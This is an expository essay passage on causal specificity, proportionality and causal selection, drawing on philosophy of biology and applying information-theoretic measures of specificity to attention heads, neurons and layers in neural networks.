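# Causal specificity, proportionality and INUS conditions as measures of selectivity in neural network explanations

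## Background: interventions, transformer components and the selection of causes

Philosophers of causation use causal specificity, proportionality and INUS conditions to describe how the many causes of a single effect differ. On one common reading, a cause is specific if changing it in many ways changes the effect in many ways. It is proportional if its description includes just enough detail to account for the effect. An INUS condition is an indispensable part of one combination of factors that suffices for the effect, though another combination would also suffice. Philosophers developed these ideas using examples of house fires, pecking pigeons and genes.

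Causal specificity, proportionality and INUS conditions are useful to people who study the inside of neural networks. A language model produces each word through thousands of internal parts. Nearly all of them make some difference to the result, but an explanation that lists them all explains very little, so researchers have to choose which ones to include. Biologists have made the same kind of choice for decades, and philosophers of biology have long argued over whether anything justifies it.

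### Genes, enzymes and causal selection

To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA. An enzyme called RNA polymerase moves along the DNA and strings RNA units together in the matching order. Other machinery then assembles a protein using the messenger RNA as a template. The cell needs both the DNA and the polymerase to make messenger RNA, but when biologists explain an RNA molecule's sequence, they cite the DNA and leave the enzyme in the background. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, grants that the cellular surroundings are as causally necessary as the genes, even for something as closely tied to the genes as the order of amino acids in a protein.

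Causal selection means choosing which known causes to include in an explanation. The problem is finding a justification for the choice beyond our own interests. John Stuart Mill thought there was none. He wrote in the nineteenth century that science has no ground for separating the cause of a phenomenon from its conditions. *Causal selection in context* uses the stock example of a forest fire that needed both a dropped cigarette and oxygen, where everyone blames the cigarette. Calling the cigarette a trigger and the oxygen a structuring condition helps only if some property also distinguishes triggers from structuring conditions in other cases.

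In biology, Mill's doubt became the causal parity thesis, the claim that nothing justifies giving DNA a privileged place in explanations. Its main defenders belong to Developmental Systems Theory, a school associated with Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. Weber (2017) sets out their case in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*. They argue that an organism passes on a whole developmental matrix, which includes cell organelles, chemical marks on the chromosomes and gradients of molecules in the egg, as well as genes. They also argue that every sense of the word "information" that fits DNA and RNA also fits something else in the cell. They accept that DNA and an enzyme do different jobs, but deny that this difference puts DNA in a category of its own.

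Waters replies that in a bacterium the polymerase is much the same from one RNA molecule to the next, while the DNA sequence differs, so the actual differences among the RNA molecules come from actual differences in the DNA. Waters calls the DNA the actual difference maker and the polymerase a merely potential one, because it would make a difference if it varied. In cells with a nucleus, the splicing agents, which cut pieces out of the RNA before the cell uses it, also vary and also change the product. For those cells, Waters adds that DNA is a more specific actual difference maker than the splicing agents.

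Weber gives real cases that the first half of this reply does not cover. Reticulocytes, the precursors of red blood cells, make only haemoglobin. Their RNA has no relevant variation, so by Waters's definition it makes no actual difference, yet a biologist would describe its role just as in any other cell. Waters could answer that reticulocytes look this way only because other cells are unlike them. That may be right, but Waters would then be conceding that whether the RNA makes an actual difference depends on which variation one counts.

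### Woodward's interventionist account

Both sides of this dispute can use the same theory of causation. On James Woodward's interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in the circumstances at hand. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X=x).

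Setting a variable differs from observing it. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a coming storm, so seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand gives no such reason, because it cuts the link from air pressure to the needle and so removes the correlation. In symbols, P(storm | needle=low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(needle=low)) equals P(storm).

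Not every meddling counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that Woodward places on an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- The intervention alone fixes the value of X.
- It does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill fails here if the ritual of taking it makes them feel better whatever the pill contains.
- Nothing that affects Y by another route brings the intervention about. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before choosing where to set the needle breaks this rule.
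- It leaves Y's other causes at the values they had, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

The size of a causal effect is the value of Y under do(X=x) minus its value under do(X=x′), in background circumstances B. B matters because, when causes interact, the same change in X can have a large effect on Y in one setting and none in another.

The conditions mention causes, so the account cannot reduce causation to something else. It offers a test for causes that many things pass. A gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of the plant's death, since watering it would have saved it. Oxygen and RNA polymerase also pass. The theory separates causes from non-causes but does not settle which causes should be included in an explanation.

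### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all recent language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, that every layer can read and add to. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP block, a bank of simple units called neurons that works on one position at a time. Every head and every MLP block reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back. The vector at the end is therefore a sum:

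final vector = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

where the embedding is the vector with which the token started (some models add a code for its position). A last step turns the final vector into one score, a logit, for each token that might come next. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a laboratory animal, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads, and 36,864 neurons.

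A transformer is a causal graph in Pearl's sense, with its components as nodes and the residual stream as the wiring between them. A component is any part one can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a direction in the activations. Experimenters have more access to a transformer than biologists have to a cell. They can stop the computation, overwrite one head's output and let the rest run. This is almost exactly Pearl's do(C=c), and they can check in the code whether it meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

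Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, recall that early connectionists disabled units at random and found graceful degradation, meaning that performance declined gradually rather than collapsing. Researchers now more often ablate a chosen component to learn what it contributes.

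Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose an experimenter asks the model for the city of the Eiffel Tower in one prompt and the city of the Colosseum in another. The experimenter pastes one head's activation from the Paris run into the Rome run and measures how far the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome". This measures the effect of changing the content the head carries, whereas ablation measures the effect of removing the head's usual contribution.

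A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that is hypothesised to produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains.

Researchers use sparse autoencoder features to address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading hypothesis that this happens because models store features as nearly perpendicular directions, which lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit has its own direction, which researchers can turn up or down in the running model.

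### Why the selection problem returns

Woodward's test counts nearly every component of GPT-2 small as a cause of the model's writing "Paris". This is because the model rescales the final vector by a measure of the vector's overall spread before computing the logits. A head that adds almost anything to the residual stream changes that spread, and therefore the logits, even if what it adds points in a direction that the last step otherwise ignores. Later layers also read what the head wrote, which changes what they compute. The output would stay the same only if these effects cancelled exactly.

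Most of these effects are tiny. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads with little observable loss of performance. Much practical work roughly ranks components by the size of their effect and keeps the top of the list, but somebody has to pick the cutoff. A small effect may also mean that another head compensated for the one switched off. A more serious problem is that effect size does not distinguish the DNA from the polymerase, since removing the enzyme has the largest possible effect. The closest thing to the polymerase in a transformer is probably the final rescaling step. Disabling it may ruin the output, but moderate changes to it mostly make the model more or less confident and leave its ranking of the candidate tokens largely unchanged, so few people would say that it explains why the model wrote "Paris" and not "Rome".

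If causes can't be selected by size, the choice may depend partly on purpose. The philosopher Lauren Ross divides causal selection into a pragmatic part and an objective part. Investigators first decide what they want to control, and which causes give that control is then a matter of fact. *Causal selection in context* objects that the two parts are not so separate, because researchers' aims depend on the causes that their existing methods can find. Geneticists had powerful tools for studying genes, so they came to ask questions that could be answered by studying genes.

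The objection has at least as much force for neural networks. Attention heads are easy to patch, so many papers explain models in terms of heads. Explanations in terms of features multiplied once sparse autoencoders became available. A measure of selectivity would not remove this bias, because researchers must first choose which components to measure. It could still show whether the component they singled out is more selective than the ones they passed over.

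### Causes of an output and constituents of a behaviour

Interpretability researchers often say they are looking for mechanisms. The new mechanists, a school of philosophers who came to prominence around 2000, studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things and found that these scientists seldom appeal to laws. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation has to name the relevant parts, say what each one does, and show how their arrangement produces the result, whereas a list of important attention heads at most names the parts.

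Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want the same standard for AI systems. They illustrate its benefit with the image model CLIP, which would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and knowing this part of the model's organisation made the mistake predictable.

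There is less agreement about what should count as a part. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, assumes for the sake of argument that a neuron is an entity because it is a mathematical abstraction of something in the hardware. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a proposed set of parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On their view, heads, neurons and features can all be good parts for different purposes, so we have more need of a way to compare them.

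Mechanists also distinguish causing an activity from being a component of it, a distinction that everyday talk about "what an attention head does" obscures. When a touch to the head makes a worm back away, the touch causes the retreat, and the firing of certain neurons in between is a component of the worm's turning-when-touched. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, argue that a component cannot cause the activity it belongs to, because it would then have to cause itself. For example, the rising phase of a nerve impulse does not cause the impulse, because it is the first part of it.

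The same goes for a transformer. On a single prompt, a head's output and the final logit are distinct variables, and the head's output comes first. Setting it to another value changes the logit, so the head's activity is a cause of the logit. The model's behaviour is the whole process that starts from prompts of a certain kind and ends in the right completions. The head's activity is one stage of that process and so a constituent of the behaviour. The claim "This head causes the model to recall capital cities" confuses causing an output with being a constituent of a behaviour, though its meaning is usually clear.

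An account of mechanisms has to distinguish constituents from parts that are merely present, such as a worm's gut while the worm turns. Craver's older criterion was mutual manipulability, which counts a part as a constituent if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole and changing that behaviour changes the part. Critics replied that an intervention on the whole cannot be surgical, because it also changes the parts. Craver and colleagues now define a constituent as anything on a causal path between the input and the output, and treat the experiments as evidence that a part lies on such a path. This removes the incoherence but does little to solve the problem of too many causes in transformers, because almost every component lies on some path from prompt to logit and so counts as a constituent.

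Specificity and proportionality describe how a cause relates to its effect, so they apply to the head's effect on the logit. J. L. Mackie introduced INUS conditions to analyse causes, and a few mechanists, including Mark Couch, have since also used them to determine which parts belong to a mechanism.

### Three meanings of "selective"

The word "selective" often describes what a component responds to. A neuron in an image model that becomes active for curves and little else has this kind of selectivity, or input selectivity. Researchers can establish it by observation alone, running many inputs and recording when the neuron is active. It therefore has the weakness that Millière and Buckner find in probing, where researchers train a separate classifier to read some property off a model's activations. A component can track a property perfectly while the rest of the model makes no use of it.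 Millière and Buckner compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might manage it, but nobody would conclude that the pond does anything with the word.

Selectivity can also mean fine control over the output. A component has this kind of selectivity, called range-of-influence specificity, when many different settings of the component lead to many different results, as different DNA sequences lead to different RNAs. Only interventions can reveal this specificity.

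An engineer who wants to delete one fact from a model needs to know whether changing a component will change anything else. A component that affects only one thing comes close to what philosophers call one-to-one specificity, in which each cause has a single effect and each effect has a single cause. The related practical measure is isolation, the degree to which an intervention changes its target without changing other effects.

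A component can have any of these without the others. A head that copies a name from earlier in the text into the output may be active on nearly every page of a novel, so its input selectivity is poor, yet varying what it carries could make the model write any of hundreds of names. A feature that is active only on Arabic text has excellent input selectivity, but turning it up might only switch the language of the answer, which is coarse control. Its isolation would also be bad, because the switch would alter every word that follows. On Waters's account, DNA is privileged because of its actual variation and fine control. It would rate much worse on isolation, since many genes affect several traits at once.

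### Entropy and mutual information

Fine control invites a number, and the usual unit is the bit. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, because it has six equally likely outcomes instead of two. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

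Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C)

where H(E|C) is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, once C is known. Toss a coin and roll a die separately, and the mutual information is zero. Now rig a machine so that heads makes the die land on 1, 2 or 3 and tails makes it land on 4, 5 or 6, with equal chances within each group. Before anyone looks at the coin, the die has 2.58 bits of entropy. Afterwards three faces remain, which is log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. The coin supplies the missing 1 bit.

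Mutual information by itself does not measure causation. It is symmetric, so its value for the coin and the die is the same whichever one is treated as the cause. A barometer reading also shares considerable mutual information with the next storm without causing it. To measure the causal influence of C, one has to set C by intervention and compute the mutual information from the results. In the machine, setting the coin changes where the die lands, but turning the die over by hand does not affect the coin.

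The answer also depends on how often each value of C occurs. If the coin is weighted to show heads nine times in ten, its mutual information with the die drops from 1 bit to about 0.47, although the mechanism is unchanged. A variable's mutual information with another variable also can't exceed its own entropy. An experiment that either ablates a head or leaves it alone gives that head only two states, so the head's measured influence on the output is at most 1 bit, however finely it controls the output in normal use.

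## Specificity as range of influence, measured in bits

Measuring how finely a component controls the output requires setting the component to many values and recording the output for each. Philosophers arrived at the idea of varying a cause, instead of only removing it, while working on an older puzzle about backup causes.

### From Lewis's influence to Woodward's radio

On the simplest counterfactual analysis of causation, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) discusses a case that defeats this analysis. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who know that they must obey the senior officer if the orders conflict. The soldiers advance because the major told them to, but they would still have advanced if either officer alone had kept quiet, so the analysis does not distinguish the major's order from the sergeant's.

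If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed almost nothing. Lewis defines an "alteration" of an event as a version of it, or a close substitute for it, that differs in some detail. C influences E if there is a substantial range of fairly close alterations of C (C₁, C₂, and so on) and a range of alterations of E (E₁, E₂, and so on), not all the same, such that E₁ would have followed C₁, E₂ would have followed C₂, and so on.

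If two attention heads carry the same name to the output, and later layers use the second only when the first is ablated, ablating the first may change nothing. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the first head was not being used. Patching a different name into each head in turn would show which head controls the output.

Lewis also faced a version of the problem of too many causes. A distant planet's gravity slightly changes a thrown rock's path, and so slightly changes how the rock shatters a bottle, much as nearly every component of GPT-2 small slightly changes the logits. Lewis answers that people are entitled to neglect negligible differences, and that influence comes in degrees. The degree depends on how many alterations of the cause there are, how far apart they are, and how much the resulting effects differ. He gives no formula for combining these, and describes the degrees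 as "rough and multidimensional".

Lewis wanted to use this pattern of dependence, called influence, to define causation. Woodward instead uses it to describe a property that some causal relations have and others lack, as Weber explains in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*. Waters combines influence with actual variation, so a specific actual difference maker must take many, though not necessarily all, of its possible states in the population under study.

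Woodward's 2010 version, labelled INF after Lewis's "influence", applies to a cause and an effect that each have several possible states. Each state of the cause should always or nearly always lead to a single state of the effect. Few states of the cause should lead to the same state of the effect, and most states of the effect should be reachable from some state of the cause. This pattern has to hold under interventions, and the time and place of the effect should vary with the time and place of the cause. When a relation fully meets these conditions, the states of the cause and the states of the effect match one to one.

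Woodward illustrates the idea with a radio. The on/off switch affects whether a listener hears anything, while the tuning dial selects what the listener hears. Both cause the sound, but the dial is the more specific cause. RNA polymerase resembles the switch, and DNA resembles the dial. These causes are different enough to compare easily, but the terms "many", "most" and "not too many" give little help in comparing two attention heads that each control the output fairly well.

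### A formula for specificity

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, replaced these loose quantities with mutual information computed from interventions:

I(E; do C) = H(E) − H(E | do C)

Both terms have to come from the same set of interventions, so the entropy of the model's output in ordinary use will usually be the wrong number for H(E). If the experimenter picks the value c with probability P(c), the calculation is

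P(e) = Σ_c P(c) P(e | do(C=c))

I(E; do C) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_e P(e | do(C=c)) log₂ [P(e | do(C=c)) / P(e)]

Each value of C contributes according to how far it moves the probabilities of the effect from their average. The same expression had already appeared in work on causal networks. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) credits it to Ay and Polani, who called it information flow, and notes that it becomes ordinary mutual information if observations replace the interventions. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined until one specifies the probabilities P(c).

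Four small mappings show how the formula behaves. In each of them C has four states, and the experimenter uses them equally often.

| What the states of C do | H(E) | H(E given do C) | Specificity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each produces its own effect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two produce one effect, two produce another | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each produces one of its own two effects, at random | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All produce the same effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

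The second mapping loses one bit because some settings of C produce the same effect. In the third, C still has 2 bits of specificity, even though each state of C can lead to either of two effects, so setting C doesn't fully determine E. Woodward's condition would rate this mapping lower for that reason. The formula measures how much control C provides over E but not how much E varies once C is set, so one-to-one specificity needs a different measure.

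The formula helps distinguish the final rescaling step from an informative head, which effect size alone could not do. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates for the next word. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 at one setting of the rescaling step and 0.7 at another. If the experimenter uses the two settings equally often, the average probability is 0.8, and the specificity is 0.722 − 0.675, or about 0.05 bits. A head whose content can make the probability of "Paris" either 0.9 or 0.1, again equally often, has a specificity of 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. Disabling either component might ruin the answer, but the head has about ten times as much control over which city the model predicts.

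Schamberg and colleagues compare mutual information, which is measured in bits, with the average causal effect. The average causal effect is how much the average outcome would change, in its own units such as dollars or logits, if one changed the cause from one chosen value to another. Mutual information is harder to interpret, but it also reflects changes that leave the average the same, such as a change in how widely the outcomes spread.

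Entropy also doesn't measure how much the effects differ from one another, which mattered to Lewis. A head that can switch the answer between "Paris" and "Lyon" may have the same number of bits as one that can switch it between "Paris" and "banana". A researcher who cares about this difference has to define the effect variable to reflect it, for instance by recording only whether the answer is a city.

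### When the switch outranks the dial

Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, calculates the specificity of the radio's dial and switch in bits. The dial has eight settings, each with its own station, and the experimenter uses every combination of dial and switch equally often. Half the time there is silence, and each station plays one sixteenth of the time, so the entropy of the sound is 2.5 bits. Knowing the dial setting leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, about whether the radio is on, so the dial has a specificity of 1.5 bits. Knowing the switch position leaves 3 bits of uncertainty when the radio is on and none when it is off, an average of 1.5 bits, so the switch has a specificity of 1 bit.

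The dial is more specific than the switch by less than one might expect. With four stations, both have a specificity of 1 bit. Each doubling of the number of stations adds half a bit to the dial's specificity, so it reaches 2 bits with 16 stations and 2.5 with 32. The switch stays at 1 bit because it has only two states.

An attention head has a similar structure. One part of its computation determines which earlier position it reads, and another determines what it copies from there. Imagine a head whose content D is one of four tokens with equal probability. A gate G passes the content on to the output Y with probability p, and otherwise the model writes a fifth, default token. The uncertainty about Y has two parts. There is the question of whether the gate is open, which has the binary entropy

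h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

and, in the fraction p of cases where it is open, there are 2 more bits of uncertainty about which of the four tokens comes through. So

H(Y) = h(p) + 2p

Setting D removes the uncertainty about the token but not about the gate, so H(Y | do D) = h(p). Setting G does the reverse, and H(Y | do G) = 2p. Subtracting gives

I(Y; do D) = 2p

I(Y; do G) = h(p)

| Probability that the gate is open | Bits for the content D | Bits for the gate G |
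|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.47 |

The content is the more specific cause when the gate is open more than half the time, and the gate is more specific when it is open less than half the time. All three rows have the same wiring and differ only in how often the gate is open, which is part of the choice of distribution.

The content and the gate tie at one half because there are four possible tokens. With eight, the content has 3p bits and exceeds the gate once the gate is open more than about 29% of the time. With 1,024, it has 10p bits and the threshold falls to about 0.3%, so if a head can carry any of a thousand names, its content has more bits than its gate in almost any realistic setting. If a head carries only "he" or "she", its content has p bits, which exceeds the gate's h(p) only when the gate is open more than about 77% of the time.

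Calcott calls this kind of comparison competitive, because it computes one total for each cause and ranks the causes by their totals. The hierarchical alternative treats the switch as a background cause that controls the relation between the dial and the sound. With the radio on, the eight-station dial has 3 bits of specificity. With the radio off, it has none and is not a cause of the sound. The switch selects between these two relations, which counts as 1 bit of specificity if both positions are equally likely. A hierarchical description of the attention head gives the content 2 bits when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. This description holds for any value of p and is more informative to an engineer than the totals in the table.

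Calcott developed the hierarchical approach for a biological problem that has a close parallel in language models. In 1924 Spemann and Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg and produced an embryo with two heads. Embryologists first thought the cluster sent instructions for building a head, which would make it what biologists call an instructive cause. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build a head and that the cluster only triggered them to do so, which makes it a permissive cause.

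Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally just the less specific ones. Calcott argues that comparing two specificities does not capture the distinction between permissive and instructive causes, and the attention head example supports this. At p = 0.1 the gate has higher specificity in bits than the content, yet it still only lets the content through. A feature that switches a model's answers into Arabic is probably permissive too, since the knowledge of Arabic lies elsewhere in the network.

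### Measuring a component of a transformer

An experimenter could compute the same quantity for a real component. Suppose a head seems to carry a person's name from earlier in a text to the place where the model has to write it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the states. The experimenter runs the model on prompts that differ only in the name, say Anna, Boris, Carla or David, and saves the head's output each time. For a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, the states could be several levels of activation. For a circuit, they are joint settings of all its parts.
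2. Choose how often to use each state. Equal probabilities are the simplest choice.
3. Choose the effect variable, such as which of the four names the model writes next, with a fifth category for everything else.
4. Run the model. The experimenter pastes every saved state into every one of a set of background prompts, so that the choice of state does not depend on the prompt.
5. Record the probabilities of the possible effects, average them for each state, and apply the formula.

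The fifth step is easier than in biology, where researchers have to count outcomes over many trials, because a single run of a language model gives the probability of every possible next token. Four states and 200 background prompts require 800 runs. Suppose each state gives its own name an average probability of 0.85 and each of the other names 0.05. Then H(E) is 2 bits, H(E | do C) is 0.85 bits, and the head's specificity is about 1.15 bits out of a possible 2.

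The measured specificity can depend on whether the experimenter averages over the prompts before or after computing the entropies. Suppose a head carries either the instruction "write the first name mentioned" or "write the second". Half the background prompts mention Anna and then Boris, and the other half mention Boris and then Anna. If the experimenter averages the probabilities first, each instruction leads to each name half the time, so the head gets 0 bits. If the experimenter computes the specificity within each prompt and then averages, the head gets 1 bit. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures control over the name by somebody who does not know the prompt, and the second measures control by somebody who does. An experimenter who uses only the first method can miss heads that work with positions or roles instead of particular words.

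Scoring components one at a time can also hide joint control. Suppose the model writes "yes" when exactly one of two heads is active and "no" otherwise, and the experimenter independently switches each head on half the time. Knowing how one head was set then gives no information about the answer, while knowing how both were set gives one full bit. An experimenter who ranked the heads by their individual scores would drop both, even though together they determine the answer.

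Measuring larger groups of components avoids this mistake but favours larger groups over smaller ones. If the experimenter sets the components independently and keeps the same probabilities throughout, adding a component to a group never lowers the group's specificity. The entire final vector fixes all the logits, so an experimenter who sets it freely can obtain any result that any component could produce. By specificity alone, the best explanation of the output would therefore be the final vector. Specificity can help to compare candidates of similar size, but how much to include is a question of proportionality.

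There is a statistical bias too when the experimenter samples tokens instead of using the model's probabilities. Chance differences between small samples look like control. For a component with no effect at all, the expected estimate is roughly

(number of states − 1) × (number of effects − 1) / (2N ln 2)

bits, where N is the number of runs. With 20 states, 20 possible effects and 2,000 runs, a useless component would appear to have about 0.13 bits. The experimenter can check for this by shuffling the record of which state went with which run and computing the estimate again. Whatever remains after shuffling is an illusion of control.

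### Continuous activations

Four names are a discrete set of states, but a head's activation is a list of continuous numbers. Schamberg and colleagues note that the definitions of the measures extend fairly easily to continuous variables, but the methods for estimating the measures from data do not.

One difficulty is that the estimate can grow without limit as the number of tested activations increases. A model's computation is deterministic until it draws a token, and two different activations almost always produce slightly different logits. If the experimenter pastes in 1,000 different activations and counts every distinct set of logits as a separate effect, the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10 bits. Nearly every component would get this same estimate, including those whose influence is too small to notice. With 1,000,000 activations, they would all get nearly 20 bits.

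Sorting the values into bins stops the growth, but the result then depends on the width of the bins, and the number of combinations becomes enormous. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers before a final step writes them into the residual stream. With eight bins per number, there are 8⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible states, and no experiment could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

Measuring the control that a component has over a short list of outputs is much more manageable. On a given prompt, the experimenter can draw saved activations at random, paste them in one by one and record the probability of each output on the list. The specificity is then

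H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(probabilities)

This measure doesn't require binning the activations, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of outputs. The choice of outputs strongly affects the result because it determines which differences count. For example, a head that controls tense scores almost zero if the only outputs considered are four names.

The source of the activations also matters. Random numbers would cover the space more evenly than saved activations, but most would put the model into states it never reaches in use. How far an experimenter should go beyond ordinary activations depends on which interventions count.

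### Effective information in small trained networks

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information, which is the specificity formula with one particular choice of interventions. The experimenter sets every neuron in a layer to a random value, independently and with all values equally likely, sorts the activations into bins, and computes the mutual information between that layer and the next. They chose random values so that their description of the network's wiring would not depend on any set of inputs.

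They first varied the weight of a single connection between two neurons. At low weights, changing the first neuron barely affects the second. As the weight grows, effective information rises to a peak and then falls, because a very strong connection saturates the second neuron. If that neuron is a sigmoid, for example, nearly every input pushes its output close to 0 or 1. The peak is at a weight of about 2.72 for sigmoid neurons, about 1.31 for tanh neurons, and 1 for ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Ranking connections by the size of their weights would therefore put some that act almost like switches above others that provide finer control.

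Several connections that meet at one neuron can interfere. If two neurons feed the same target, the target's value may not reveal which of them changed. To separate these effects, Marrow and colleagues add up the information that each connection would carry if it were alone, and call the total sensitivity. The shortfall caused by overlap is degeneracy:

effective information = sensitivity − degeneracy

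Degeneracy is a precise counterpart to Woodward's worry that many states of a cause may lead to the same effect. Plotting degeneracy against sensitivity gives the "causal plane". A layer can move on this plane during training even if its effective information stays the same.

They then followed two kinds of network through training, with three runs of each. One classified irises into three species from four features and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognised handwritten digits. To make the calculation feasible, they shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 5 by 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4, which gave layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5. For each measurement they injected ten million random samples.

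Effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat once the network began to overfit, improving on its training examples but not on new ones. In many runs, the hidden and output layers first became more sensitive and later more degenerate. That order makes sense for a classifier, which must respond to its input but also give the same answer to many different images of a 3.

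The layers of the digit network moved further apart in the causal plane than those of the iris network. Marrow and colleagues take this as a sign that a network's causal structure adapts to the complexity of its task. However, the two kinds of network also differed in size and training length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task. A better-controlled test, in which they added redundant layers to the digit network, supports part of their interpretation. The network trained just as accurately, and the extra layers hardly moved in the causal plane.

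They also looked for joint control like that of the two "yes" and "no" heads. They computed the information that each neuron carries about each neuron in the next layer while the whole layer varies, then subtracted the sum of these amounts from the effective information. The difference grew larger in the digit networks than in the iris networks. It does not measure joint control alone, because several neurons may carry the same information, which the sum then counts more than once. This can make the difference negative.

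The main obstacle to using the method is the amount of computation it requires. With eight bins per neuron, the estimates of effective information converged within ten million samples only for layers up to six neurons wide, and a six-neuron layer already has 262,144 possible states. Marrow and colleagues report that ten million samples were enough for their networks, but the first layer of the digit network has 25 inputs, well beyond the widths in their convergence tests, so its values are less reliable than the others. The simpler sums over pairs of neurons require less computation, and for larger layers Marrow and colleagues estimated them by fitting a curve to the results for up to two million samples and extrapolating.

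Griffiths and colleagues applied their formula to a simple model of mRNA production, Calcott to a radio and a model of embryonic development, and Marrow and colleagues to the layers of classifiers that were tiny even by 2020 standards. Effective information, as Marrow and colleagues used it, describes a whole layer, whereas causal selection needs a value for each candidate component. None of these works reports the specificity of a component in a transformer.

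## Choosing which interventions count

A component's specificity in bits depends on P(c), the probability that the experimenter sets it to each state c. Suppose a head can carry any of four names, and the model writes whichever name it carries. If the experimenter sets the head to each name equally often, its specificity is 2 bits. Specificity falls to about 0.24 bits if the head is set to "Anna" 97% of the time and to each other name 1% of the time, and to zero if it is always set to "Anna".

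One could instead report the channel capacity, which is the largest value that any set of probabilities gives. For this head it is 2 bits, however often each name occurs. But the capacity still depends on which states the head is allowed to take, and including activations that the head never produces might change it. Philosophers of biology have argued about how to choose both the probabilities and the states, using genes as their examples.

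### Possible, actual and relevant variation

The debate that followed *Measuring Causal Specificity* has three main options:

- **INF** includes every state that the cause could possibly take, usually with equal probabilities. It follows Woodward's definition.
- **SAD** includes only the states that occur in a particular population, with the frequencies they have there. It is a stricter version of Waters's idea of a specific actual difference maker.
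- **REL** includes the potential variation that is relevant to the question, whether or not it occurs in the population. Somebody has to say what makes variation relevant.

Griffiths and colleagues tested SAD on DSCAM, a fruit fly gene that helps neurons distinguish their own branches from those of other neurons. The gene contains four clusters of interchangeable segments, and splicing keeps one segment from each. *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* reports cluster sizes of 12, 48, 33 and 2, which allow 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 different proteins.

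The neurons in a fly's brain all carry the same DSCAM gene, so in that population the DNA has one state and 0 bits. Splicing has log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. Griffiths and colleagues also looked at two less extreme cases:

| Case | Bits for splicing | Bits for DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Fly DSCAM: one gene with 38,016 variants | 15.2 | 0 |
| Human homologues: two genes with 3 variants each | 1.6 | 1 |
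| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules: about 100 genes with about 150 variants each | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Splicing scores higher than DNA on specificity in every case, though only slightly higher in the last. This counts against Waters's claim that DNA is more specific.

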